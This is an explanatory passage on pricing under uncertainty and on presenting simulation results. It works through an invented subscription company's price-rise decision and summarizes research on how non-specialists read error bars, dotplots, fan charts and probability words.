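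Companies also choose when to raise prices. If they do so when demand is strong, their customers will look less sensitive to price than they are. *Guardrailed Elasticity Pricing* addresses this by using randomized tests where they exist, and price changes that reach some regions before others.

A company can survey customers about prices it hasn't charged yet, but people tend to overstate what they would pay. In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) combined 77 studies that compared hypothetical answers with what people paid when real money was at stake. The hypothetical answers were 21% too high on average. By that measure, a customer who claims to be willing to pay $120 would pay about $99, and might cancel at $110. The overstatement was larger with indirect methods, in which people choose between products with different features and prices,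 than with direct questions, although many researchers prefer indirect methods.

Simulated respondents may have the same problem. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) found that AI models could closely reproduce people's answers in 57 surveys about personal care products, but those answers were stated intentions, not purchases (*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*). Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested AI travel assistants and found that the models' choices generally implied a higher willingness to pay than human benchmarks, and that the wording of the prompt could change how much they were willing to pay (*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*).

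### Comparing the options in the same trials

Suppose for now that the rise adds exactly one point to churn. With the managers' churn range of 2% to 6%, year-end cash runs from −$126,000 to $145,000 at the old price and from −$82,000 to $197,000 at the new one. The large overlap between these ranges makes the choice look closer than it does when the results are matched by the churn rate drawn in each trial.

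| Churn drawn, before any price effect | Cash at $100 | Cash at $110 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $145,000 | $197,000 | $52,000 |
| 3% | $70,000 | $120,000 | $50,000 |
| 4% | $0 | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| 5% | −$65,000 | −$19,000 | $46,000 |
| 6% | −$126,000 | −$82,000 | $45,000 |

The price rise is better than no change in every trial. The ranges overlap because a good year at the old price beats a bad year at the new one, but the company will face the same underlying churn rate whichever price it charges. The rise cuts the chance of running out of cash from 33% to about 14%, because the company runs out only if churn is above about 4.7%, instead of 4%.

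A tool that simulates each option separately, with new random numbers, loses this information. If someone then paired the first trial of one run with the first trial of the other, and so on, the rise would look worse in more than a quarter of the pairs. The earlier formula for combining two standard deviations also works for the difference between two options, with a minus sign before the last term:

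√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2 × ρ × σ₁ × σ₂)

The two results have standard deviations of about $60,000 and $62,000. With separate draws, their correlation ρ is zero and their difference has a standard deviation of $86,000. With shared draws, ρ is almost 1 and the standard deviation of the difference is less than $2,000. Over 1,000 trials, sharing draws reduces the standard error of the average gain from about $2,700 to about $50.

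Simulation textbooks call this method *common random numbers*. *Comparing System Configurations* likens it to having the same worker try both the old and the new way of doing a job, so that a difference between workers isn't mistaken for a difference between methods. In a spreadsheet, both options should read the same churn cell in each row, and another column should subtract one result from the other. In *Decisions in Motion*, Vinueza (2025) does something similar for competing suppliers, calculating a rival's costs by multiplying each cost drawn for the current supplier by a factor, such as 1.4 for testing work.

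Starting both simulations from the same random numbers is not always enough. If a model simulates customers one by one and stops drawing numbers for those who have left, one extra cancellation changes the random numbers that every later customer receives. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) address this kind of misalignment in disease models in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, and some of their applications then needed less than a tenth as many runs. For the subscription company, assigning each customer a fixed random number for each month would be enough.

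Using the same random numbers for both options can also make the comparison noisier. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* describes an inventory model where this happened because the shared numbers moved the options' results in opposite directions. That can't happen here, because higher churn reduces cash at both prices.

### When the reaction is uncertain too

Every trial assumed the same one-point effect, so "better in every trial" is not a guarantee. The managers don't know the true effect. The streaming data suggests anything from no visible effect to about two points, and the larger jumps followed price rises of well over 10% and may have had other causes. A cautious assumption for the invented company might be another triangular distribution, with a minimum of zero, a most likely value of one point and a maximum of three points.

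Each trial now draws the churn rate at the old price and the extra churn from the price rise. It uses the old-price churn rate for both options and adds the extra churn only at $110.

| | No change | Rise, one extra point | Rise, zero to three extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of running out of cash | 33% | 14% | 25% |
| Trials in which the rise is worse | – | 0% | 28% |
| Average gain from the rise | – | $49,000 | $26,000 |

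The 80% interval for the gain runs from a loss of about $35,000 to a gain of $81,000. The price rise still looks like the better choice for this year's cash, but it is now risky. The result depends heavily on the highest extra churn assumed. The rise is worse than no change in only about 5% of trials if that maximum is two points, and in 44% if it is four. Over two years, with the original range and permanent extra churn, it is worse in about two-thirds of trials.

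The result also depends on whether the price rise adds a fixed amount to churn or multiplies it. If churn at the old price is 3%, multiplying it by one and a third gives the same result as adding one percentage point. But multiplying would produce a gain of $79,000 if churn at the old price were 2%, and a loss of $14,000 if it were 6%.

### Finding out what to measure

A *tornado chart* shows which uncertain inputs affect a result most. The analyst sets every input to its middle value, moves one input from its 10th to its 90th percentile, and records how far the result changes. After repeating this for each input, the analyst draws the changes as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top.

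The result should be the difference between the two options, because the managers have to choose between them. The table uses the spread of sign-ups from the earlier simulation and assumes that the price rise discourages between 1% and 10% of them, with 4% as the middle value.

| Input, 10th to 90th percentile | Change in year-end cash at $110 | Change in the gain from the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly sign-ups at the old price, 28.5 to 51.5 | $160,000 | $2,000 |
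| Churn at the old price, 2.6% to 4.9% | $156,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Extra churn from the rise, 0.55 to 2.23 points | $117,000 | $117,000 |
| Sign-ups lost to the rise, 1% to 10% | $26,000 | $26,000 |

Managers who relied on a chart of year-end cash would work on improving their forecasts of sign-ups and ordinary churn. Those forecasts help them decide how much money to raise but hardly affect the choice of price, which depends mainly on the extra churn from a price rise.

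Like any one-at-a-time analysis, a tornado chart misses effects that appear only when several inputs change together. The bars also depend on the ranges entered, so if a manager is overconfident about an input, its bar will be too short.

*Rank correlation* uses the simulation trials, in which all inputs vary at once. The analyst ranks the trials by one input and again by the result, then calculates the correlation between the two rankings. With only the two churn inputs uncertain, year-end cash at $110 has a rank correlation of about −0.8 with ordinary churn and −0.6 with the extra churn. For the gain from the price rise, the correlations are close to 0 and −1, respectively. The method can miss an input that worsens the result at both extremes, and when two inputs move together, it can attribute one input's effect to the other.

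Both methods point to a price test. The company could charge a randomly chosen half of its customers $110. If churn is 3% in one half and 4% in the other, the standard error of the difference after one month is about 1.2 points, more than the effect itself. After six months, with about 3,000 monthly observations in each half, it is

√((0.03 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 3,000) = 0.47 percentage points

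If the test finds one extra point of churn, the chance that the price rise leaves the company with less cash after a year falls from 28% to about 6%, assuming the uncertainties are bell-shaped. If it finds two and a half points, the managers should probably keep the old price. The test may understate the reaction of customers who take longer than six months to reconsider. For a two-year decision, a result of one point would not help much, because it is almost exactly the break-even level. The managers would need to find out whether the extra churn fades.

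## Charts that show a range to non-specialists

The subscription company's managers have 10,000 simulated year-end cash balances to show a board that has never seen a simulation. They can draw these as a bracket, a row of bars, a widening band or a stack of dots, and some questions are easier to answer from one chart than from another. Most experiments on such charts use forecasts of weather, bus arrivals or epidemics. Their findings about how people read the shapes probably apply to cash forecasts too, but the charts may help by a different amount.

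### Reading a range as a fixed quantity

An *error bar* is a line or bracket that runs from the low end of a range to its high end, often with a mark for the central estimate. For the company's year-end cash, it would run from −$59,000 to $97,000, with a mark at $31,000. An error bar takes up little space, but readers need a label to know what the ends mean.

Some people misread a range on a chart even when it is labeled. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, describe a weather experiment in which a bracket showed the 80% interval for a temperature, next to a prominent key that explained each number. In that experiment, 36% of participants took the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the nighttime low. Joslyn and Savelli call mistaking a range of possible values for a definite forecast a *deterministic construal error*.

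The researchers tried to fix the drawing by using broken lines, blurring the ends, turning the bracket around, moving the key inside the forecast and adding a separate line for the change between day and night. They even replaced the bracket with a single temperature and a plus-or-minus figure. People kept making the error at about the same rate. It almost disappeared only when they were given plain text, and 94% of them then identified the temperatures correctly. According to Joslyn and Savelli's *Corrigendum* (2022), the text gave an 80% chance that the daytime high would be between 38°F and 44°F.

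The error led to worse decisions about frost and heat warnings. But overall, people who saw the bracket decided about as well as people who read the text, and both groups did better than people who saw only a single temperature. So even an imperfect chart of the range can be better than a single number.

Experts make similar mistakes. In another study that Joslyn and Savelli cite, a third of professional weather forecasters looked at a map of the chance of rain and thought stronger colors meant more rain. Many people also think the widening cone on a hurricane map shows a growing storm, when it shows growing uncertainty about the storm's path.

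A board member could misread the company's error bar in the same way, as the lowest and highest cash balance during the year. That reading would be badly wrong, because the company starts the year with $600,000. The weather experiment can't show how common this mistake would be. But Joslyn and Savelli expect such errors in any field, especially where readers are used to seeing definite quantities in a similar format, and financial charts usually show definite quantities.

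Another problem with error bars is that analysts also use them to show how precisely they know an average. The company's average year-end cash is $24,500, and with 10,000 trials its standard error is about $600, so an error bar of one standard error would run from $23,900 to $25,100. The bar would correctly describe the simulation's average, but a board member would probably conclude from it that the company is safe.

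### A range reduced to one number

Readers who understand that a forecast is uncertain may still use only its middle value. In *Approaches to Displaying Information to Assist Decisions under Uncertainty*, Kreye, Goh and colleagues tested this with 44 cost engineers at a conference on defense costs. Each engineer saw the past monthly cost of a raw material and a forecast with a minimum, medium and maximum. One group saw the forecast as three trend lines, another as a bar chart, and a third as a fan chart, in which shaded bands widen into the future. The engineers then estimated the cost in 2014 and 2018, choosing whether to give a single number or a range, and explained their answers.

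Between 69% and 100% of each group gave a single number, depending on the chart, the year and the amount of explanation. The true tendency was stronger, because the researchers counted an answer like "around £700" as a range.

The engineers answered the questions in the morning and again in the afternoon, this time with an explanation of the forecast values and the assumptions behind them. Among the 16 who saw a fan chart, the number who gave uncertainty as a reason for their estimate rose from one to 12. It fell from two to zero among the 13 who saw trend lines and stayed at two among the 15 who saw bars. Kreye and colleagues therefore recommend the fan chart. But the groups were small, and because the explanation always came second, some of the change could be due to answering the questions again.

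Even in the afternoon, 12 of the 16 people in the fan chart group gave a single number. A chart can make people mention uncertainty without changing the figure they use. The question they're asked probably matters too. "What will our cash be in December?" invites a single number, but people can't use the middle of the range to answer "How much should we raise to have a 90% chance of getting through the year?"

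### Histograms and cumulative curves

A *histogram* groups the results into intervals and has a bar for each, whose height shows the share of trials in that interval. A *cumulative curve* shows the share of trials at or below each amount, so it climbs from 0% to 100%. The table gives the numbers behind both charts for the company's year-end cash.

| Year-end cash | Height of the histogram bar | Cumulative curve at the top of the interval |
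|---|---|---|
| Below −$100,000 | 2% | 2% |
| −$100,000 to −$50,000 | 11% | 13% |
| −$50,000 to $0 | 21% | 33% |
| $0 to $50,000 | 28% | 62% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 30% | 91% |
| Above $100,000 | 9% | 100% |

(Some figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

A histogram shows the general shape well, but it draws attention to the tallest bar. In a 1987 experiment, Ibrekk and Morgan showed nine kinds of chart to 49 well-educated people (described in the Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty*, 2013). When asked to find the average on a smooth version of a histogram, people tended to choose the peak unless the chart marked the average. Those who knew some statistics did not do significantly better.

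This mistake would mislead the company's board. The tallest bar covers $50,000 to $100,000, so a board member who looks for the peak would come away with the original plan's single figure of $70,000, which the simulation was supposed to improve on. The simulation's average is only $24,500.

A reader has to add up three bars of the histogram to find the chance of running out of cash, but can read it directly from the cumulative curve, whose height at zero is 33%. The reader can also start from a probability and find the matching cash balance. The curve reaches 10% at −$59,000, so the company needs about $59,000 more to have a 90% chance of getting through the year. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit's *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, guidance for UK government analysts, suggests a cumulative curve when the audience mainly cares about a threshold, such as whether costs will exceed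 a budget.

The evidence on whether people can read these curves is mixed. The Institute of Medicine also reports a study of seven former senior officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency. They found the cumulative curve harder to interpret than the other charts, and most said it didn't help them decide. In a much larger experiment on catching buses, described below, participants shown a cumulative curve made some of the best decisions. They used the same kind of chart up to 40 times and saw how each decision turned out, so practice may explain the difference.

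A board that sees the chart once a year won't get that practice. Ibrekk and Morgan's participants were most accurate when the chart showed the answer directly, so the managers should mark the two useful points on the curve and write the values next to them.

### Counting dots

A *quantile dotplot* replaces the bars of a histogram with a small number of dots, each representing an equally likely outcome. To draw one with 30 dots, the tool sorts the 10,000 year-end balances, divides them into 30 groups of nearly equal size, and places a dot at the middle balance of each group. It stacks dots that have similar values.

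For the company, the dots run from about −$100,000 to $125,000, with a vertical line at zero. Ten of the 30 dots lie left of the line. Readers can see how likely the company is to run out of cash this year by counting those dots.

*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such charts lead to better decisions. The 408 participants saw bus arrival predictions and chose when to go to the stop, up to 40 times each. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins for each minute watching television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute waiting at the stop. The coins became a cash bonus. Each person saw one of ten displays, which included dots, curves, intervals, text and a single arrival time with no uncertainty.

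By the last round, people who saw 50 dots made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average. That was 5 percentage points higher than the average for people who saw a single arrival time (95% interval 2 to 8 points). The 50-dot group's decisions were also more consistent. People who saw cumulative curves or 20 dots did nearly as well.

How well text worked depended on which probability it gave. Messages saying the bus had a 60% or 99% chance of arriving after a given time worked nearly as well as the best charts, but a message using 85% was hardly better than giving no uncertainty information. A single stated probability suits only some decisions, while a chart of the whole distribution lets readers find the probability they need.

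The benefit could be smaller for a business forecast because managers get less feedback. Participants learned within minutes whether they had caught the bus, and decisions with the best displays improved by about 5 points during the experiment. The company's managers have to wait until December to see one outcome. But counting ten dots out of 30 takes little practice, so the dotplot should lose less of its benefit than a cumulative curve when readers see it only once.

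Someone building the chart should watch for three things:

- The tool should not plot 30 randomly chosen trials. The number below zero would then vary from one drawing to the next, typically between seven and 13.
- The label should explain that each dot is an equally likely result for the whole company at the end of the year. Otherwise a reader could take the dots for customers or days.
- Dots close to the line deserve a comment. The company's tenth dot is only about $3,400 below zero and the eleventh is about $3,400 above it, so a small unplanned expense would change the count.

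### Fan charts

A *fan chart* shows what happens during the year, which none of the charts so far does. It has time along the bottom and shaded bands for chosen percentiles, usually around a central line. The company's 12-month chart starts at $600,000 and slopes down. The band for the 80% interval is barely visible in spring and then widens quickly. Its lower edge reaches zero in November, and by December the band extends both above and below zero.

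| End of month | Bottom of the band | Central line | Top of the band | Chance that cash has run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $445,000 | $453,000 | $458,000 | 0% |
| 6 | $282,000 | $309,000 | $327,000 | 0% |
| 9 | $114,000 | $168,000 | $207,000 | 0% |
| 11 | −$1,000 | $76,000 | $133,000 | 10% |
| 12 | −$59,000 | $31,000 | $97,000 | 33% |

The chart shows how much cash there might be in each month. It is less suited to showing when the cash might run out, because the reader has to work out what it means for an edge of the band to cross zero. The last column gives the chance that the cash will have run out by each month. If the managers extend the simulation, they get a chance of 57% by month 13 and 79% by month 14. A line or a row of bars with the five figures from month 10, when the chance is still zero, to month 14 would show the timing better than the fan chart.

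*Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that the forecasters' usual bands could hide the size and timing of an epidemic's peak. The forecasters therefore took the peak from each simulated path and charted those peaks separately.

The Bank of England made fan charts famous with its inflation forecasts, and the Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit explains how to read one. The Bank expected inflation to fall within the dark central band 30 times out of 100, and within each of two pairs of lighter bands another 30 times. Inflation should therefore fall somewhere inside the fan 90 times out of 100, and outside it the other ten. A reader who took the dark band for the whole forecast would be too confident in it, since inflation should fall outside that band 70 times out of 100.

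The 90% also applies to each quarter separately. The chance that inflation stays inside the fan for 12 quarters in a row is 28% (0.9¹²) if the quarters are independent and 90% if they move together perfectly, but the fan looks the same either way.

In 2024, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and recommended that it drop the fan charts. He argued that they had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank could not say more directly, and attracted little public attention. He recommended that the Bank instead publish alternative scenarios, which can show what might push inflation off course and how the Bank would respond. A company could similarly add one or two named events to its chart, such as the arrival of a cheaper rival, but it should keep the simulation's probabilities, which scenarios don't provide.

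People may also trust bands more than they should. *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, with 1,299 participants in total. Participants gave high trust ratings to a chart with a 95% band, but it was the chart most likely to lead them to predict the wrong trend. In the third experiment, some participants saw the same band labeled as a 50% or 25% interval, and trust remained high. A board might likewise find a band convincing without noticing whether it should contain 90% of outcomes or only 50%.

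Designers disagree about whether to show a central line. The Toolkit notes that analysts often leave it out so that readers don't fixate on one estimate, and half of the fan chart group in the cost experiment chose the medium forecast at first. But in a pilot study by Fernandes and colleagues, people performed about equally well whether or not the bus displays showed the most likely arrival time. The company could reasonably keep a thin central line, since the board will ask for a best estimate anyway, and make the zero line more prominent.

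A fan chart may not lead to better decisions than plain numbers. Joslyn and Savelli describe a 2019 experiment on shipping decisions that depended on the thickness of ice. People saw a fan chart, a box plot, a set of individual forecast lines or a numerical statement such as a 30% chance of ice thicker than one meter. The researchers found no consistent differences between the formats in people's decisions or best guesses. A numerical statement is therefore a reasonable choice when the board has only one question.

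### Individual paths

The lower edge of a fan chart looks like a path that cash could follow. In the company's simplest model, cash could follow it, because each trial keeps the same churn rate all year and a trial that starts near the bottom stays there. If churn varies from month to month, the edge connects values from different trials, and perhaps no single trial follows it.

Drawing some of the simulated paths over the bands on a chart makes it clearer what the edges mean. The Australian forecasters drew several randomly chosen paths and found that the paths helped officials avoid mistaking the edges for predicted case counts. They based this on regular conversations with those officials over several years and did not run a formal test.

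A few paths can also replace the band. Petek, Nabergoj and Štrumbelj (2025), in *A General Approach to Visualizing Uncertainty in Statistical Graphics*, show that the range covered by n random paths contains a new one, at any given date, with probability

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

If a chart shows nine simulated paths, a tenth path has an 8/10, or 80%, chance of falling within their range. The tenth is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, and only the highest and lowest places lie outside the range of the other nine. Reaching 90% takes 19 paths. These figures are averages over many possible sets of paths, so the range of any particular nine may cover more or less.

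Nine paths are too few to show a rare event reliably. The company runs out of cash by month 11 in 10% of trials, so the chance that none of nine random paths shows it is 0.9⁹, or 39%. Readers can also give individual lines too much meaning. People shown several possible hurricane tracks tend to expect more damage in a town if one happens to cross it, according to Joslyn and Savelli. In the ice experiment, people thought the forecast was more uncertain when it was drawn as separate lines than when other charts showed the same information.

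Padilla and colleagues' 2022 experiments offer a rough guide to how many lines to show. Participants' trust rose as forecasts were added and leveled off at six to nine. But each line came from a different research group, and Padilla's team chose the lines to represent the spread of forecasts, so random trials from a single model might have a different effect. According to *Designing and Evaluating Sampling Strategies for Multiple-Forecast Visualization (MFV)* (2024), existing guidance on the number of forecasts is basic, and there is only initial evidence that such charts help people predict trends.

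People also differ in how they combine several forecasts. *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 500 participants, that asked people to predict an outcome from two or four competing forecasts. Many tried to average the forecasts by eye. Others chose one forecast and ignored the rest, or relied on incidental features of the drawing, such as the point where two lines crossed or the caps at the ends of an error bar. This happened across five kinds of chart, so a better drawing may not prevent it. If three managers have different churn forecasts, the company should combine them in the simulation instead of putting three fans on one chart and leaving the board to merge them.

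The choice of quantity on the vertical axis also matters. Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, showed people in California charts of either weekly deaths, which were falling, or total deaths to date, which can never fall. Only the charts of total deaths raised people's estimates of the risk. Charts with six or more forecast lines also raised them more than the other forecast charts did, but by only about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, and a chart with no forecast had the same effect. For the subscription company, a chart of total cash spent since January would look alarming even in a good year, while a chart of monthly net burn could show an improvement just before the money runs out. The cash balance is the better choice because it shows directly how close the company is to running out of money.

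### Comparing two options

Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) found in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* that people are very bad at reading two error bars side by side, which is how many analysts would compare the old price with the new one. Their alternative, the *hypothetical outcome plot*, is an animation in which each frame shows one randomly drawn outcome, so viewers can count how often one quantity is higher than the other.

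The experiment had 288 participants, 96 for each type of chart. They saw measurements of chemicals in vials of seawater and estimated how often a vial contained more of chemical B than of chemical A. The third type of chart was a *violin plot*, which is wider where values are more common.

| Correct answer | Average error with animation | With violin plots | With error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 11 points | 37 points | 38 points |
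| 76% | 13 points | 35 points | 42 points |
| 96% | 9 points | 45 points | 54 points |
| 85%, with A and B closely related | 10 points | 63 points | 60 points |

The last row resembles the company's choice of price. A and B had the same spread and the same average difference as in the first row, but they rose and fell together, so B was higher in 85% of vials instead of 59%. Separate error bars can't show that two quantities move together. The company's cash at one price moves with its cash at the other because underlying churn affects both.

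An animation for the board would show two bars in each frame, with cash at $100 and cash at $110 from the same trial.

Animation doesn't work on paper, and viewers see only a sample of the trials. Hullman and colleagues' participants watched a median of 89 frames per chart, which takes about 36 seconds at the experiment's speed. If an event has a one-in-three chance, an estimate of that chance from 89 frames has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The animation also had no consistent advantage when people judged a single quantity. When the values were widely spread, people who watched it estimated the mean with an average error of 9.6 units, compared with 2.1 units for people who saw error bars.

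The company could more simply chart the gain from the price rise in each trial, a single quantity that a still picture can show. With extra churn of zero to three points, the price rise leaves the company worse off in 28% of trials, so about eight of 30 dots would lie below zero. No experiment described here tested this chart, but readers would count dots on it as they do on the bus display.

### Choosing a chart by the question

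The table matches each question the board is likely to ask to a chart and shows where the evidence comes from. Of the experiments above, only the one with cost engineers used a business forecast. It measured their estimates and reasons, but not the quality of their decisions.

| The board's question | Suggested chart | Basis for the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| How likely are we to run out of cash this year? | 30 dots, ten of them below zero | Transit experiment with immediate feedback |
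| How much should we raise to be 90% safe? | Cumulative curve with the answer marked | Transit experiment, but former environmental officials found the curve difficult |
| Is the higher price better for cash? | 30 dots for the difference between the prices, or an animation of paired results | Seawater experiment for the animation; reasoning from the transit experiment for the dots |
| When might the cash run out? | Chance of having run out by each month | Epidemic forecasters' experience, without a formal test |
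| How much cash might we have in each month? | Fan chart, perhaps with a few paths | Small experiment with cost engineers; epidemic forecasters' experience for the paths |

For most boards, the 30 dots and the month-by-month chances would be enough. The weather experiment is a good reason to put a plain sentence next to each chart, such as "In 10 of 30 equally likely outcomes, we run out of cash by December."

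The managers can also test a chart before the meeting. Joslyn and Savelli recommend starting with an open question about what the chart means, because mentioning uncertainty gives away the answer. A colleague who hasn't seen the forecast could look at the chart for a minute and then explain it. To compare two designs, the managers need a different colleague for each, since someone who has understood the first chart already knows what the second is about.

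## Putting the result into words and numbers

### One result, written two ways

The subscription company's simulation gives about a one-third chance of running out of cash. An analyst could report this to the board in either of two ways:

- "There is a 33.4% probability of insolvency."
- "In about one in three simulated years, cash runs out by the end of December, if monthly churn is between 2% and 6% and most likely 3%. The 6% is the managers' judgment."

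The first version describes the wrong event, because the model calculates only a cash balance. A company may run out of cash but still be able to borrow, or it may owe more than it owns while it still has money in the bank. The report should therefore state the result in terms of cash.

The first version also has no end date, although the chance rises from 33% by the end of December to 57% a month later. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit similarly notes that a "10% chance of rain" means little unless the listener knows when and where.

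The words "simulated years" show that the figure is a model probability, and the churn range shows what it depends on. The range also needs its most likely value. The Toolkit warns that readers may assume all values in a stated range are equally likely. Under that assumption, churn between 2% and 6% would give a 50% chance of running out.

Rounding removes a decimal that would change if the simulation were run again. The second version singles out the 6% guess for the highest churn because a different guess would change the result far more. The Toolkit recommends putting the two or three most important caveats first and explaining what they mean for the decision, because readers get little from a long list. It suggests that giving no figure may be better if the biggest uncertainties are outside the model.

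### What people understand by "likely"

The board might prefer words to a number, as in "We are unlikely to run out of cash." The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines such words numerically in its reports. "Very likely" means a chance above 90%, and "unlikely" means a chance below 33%.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from the reports and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. In all 25 samples, the estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so participants took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than intended and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one.

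People, including experts, also disagree with one another about what probability words mean. "Likely" might mean a chance of at least 50% to one person and at least 75% to another, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. The Institute of Medicine describes a study in which senior scientific advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency differed by a factor of about 10,000 on the lowest probability that counted as "likely" to cause cancer.

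Fixed definitions also create a problem for the subscription company. A 33.4% chance is just outside the IPCC's definition of "unlikely", so it counts as "about as likely as not". A rerun that gave 32.9% would change the label to "unlikely", although nothing about the company had changed.

Adding the number helps, but only if people see it. In Budescu's survey, participants who saw the definition next to the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", gave estimates that matched the IPCC's meaning more often in every language. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) report in *Verbal probabilities* that, in this line of research, 40% of answers matched when the number was beside the word, compared with 27% when people only had a link to a table of definitions. In one online survey, participants opened the table one time in eight.

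Wintle and colleagues then tested four formats on 924 people, using sentences from US intelligence reports. Participants gave the range of probabilities they thought each phrase stood for, and the researchers measured how much it overlapped with the official range. Someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, would score 53%, because the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with the official range in brackets after the word. A link to a table, or a note that appeared when participants hovered over the word, helped much less. In a small pilot, only four of 12 people noticed the note. A forecasting tool that labels a result "high risk" and explains the label in a pop-up will probably have the same problem.

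Even when people could see the number, many gave estimates that didn't match it. Budescu told the news site SciDev.Net (Verma, Howgego and Padma) that some participants may have been unable to set aside their own views about the climate. Similarly, a board member who is sure the company is sound might hear "one in three" and think of a lower probability.

### Percentages, frequencies and framing

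Counts are easier to use than percentages when people have to combine several probabilities. The Institute of Medicine reports an experiment in which physicians had to work out how far to trust a cancer screening test. One of 24 got the right answer from percentages, compared with 16 of 24 from counts such as "30 out of 10,000 people".

The company would face a similar problem if more than 40 customers canceled in January. In percentages, cash runs out in 33% of simulated years. About 77% of those years start with more than 40 cancellations, and so do about 12% of the others. Few board members could work out in their heads how worried to be. Counts make it easier:

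- Of 100 simulated years, 33 run out of cash, and 26 of those start with more than 40 cancellations.
- The other 67 years do not run out, and 8 of those start with more than 40 cancellations.

Of the 34 years with such a start, 26 run out of cash, or about three in four.

For a single probability, the Toolkit finds no clear preference in the research between "10%" and "1 out of 10", and advises using whichever the audience is used to. But people who are less comfortable with numbers see a risk as higher when it is given as a frequency, according to the Institute of Medicine. In a doctoral thesis based on eight experiments, Clelland found that "1 in X" wording leads people to overestimate health risks. "One in three" may therefore sound worse than "33%" to some board members.

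"One in X" wording also makes comparisons harder. The chance of running out of cash is one in three at the old price and about one in seven at the new one, if the price rise adds one point to churn. The difference is easier to see when written as "33 in 100 compared with 14 in 100".

A manager who wants the plan approved could instead report a 67% chance of getting through the year. The figure would be correct, but it leaves the listener to work out the 33% chance that cash runs out. The Toolkit recommends giving both numbers: "Cash lasts in about 67 of 100 simulated years and runs out in 33."

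### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

The evidence suggests that a numerical range reduces trust in a forecast only slightly, and less than a vague warning about uncertainty does. This may reassure managers who worry that a wide range will make the board lose confidence in the forecast.

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read an official estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Across this and two similar topics, average trust in the number was 4.52 on a seven-point scale with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague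 statement. The small drop with the range could have been due to chance.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison using COVID-19 figures with 10,519 people in 12 countries. A second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, included a forecast of 591 deaths a day in the coming week, with a range from 371 to 1,081. The range reduced trust no more for the forecast than for a current figure.

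The table gives the changes in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Study | Added to the number | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments combined | Range | −0.15 | No clear change |
| | Vague statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | Range | −0.11 | No clear change |
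| | Vague statement | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Kerr and colleagues, UK | Range | No clear change | No clear change |
| | Vague statement | −0.25 | No clear change |

In the fifth experiment, van der Bles and colleagues changed a live article on the BBC News website. Some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, others "an estimated 3.9%", and others the estimate with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Neither addition affected trust. Adding only "estimated" didn't make readers see the figure as significantly less certain, so writing "an estimated $31,000" will do little to show the board that the figure is uncertain.

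Including a best estimate with the range may help. In one of the experiments, participants trusted a report that unemployment fell "by 116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" about as much as one that gave only the 116,000. Giving only the range lowered trust by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

However, Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw future COVID-19 deaths as a range reported less trust in scientists. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022), which reports three experiments with 6,489 people, found that when people learned that a figure rested on low-quality evidence, their trust fell and they relied on the figure less. If the managers tell the board that "the 6% is our judgment", the board will therefore probably be more cautious, which is appropriate because the result depends on a guess.

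Most of these studies concern official statistics, but a board also has to decide whether to act on the managers' advice. For *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 people, in which advisers predicted events such as baseball games. People thought less of advisers who began with "I am not sure, but", yet they didn't mind "There is a 57 percent chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" (examples from Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, 2020). They did dislike "probably" from an adviser who otherwise sounded confident. So the managers can state the one-in-three chance firmly, without apologizing for it.

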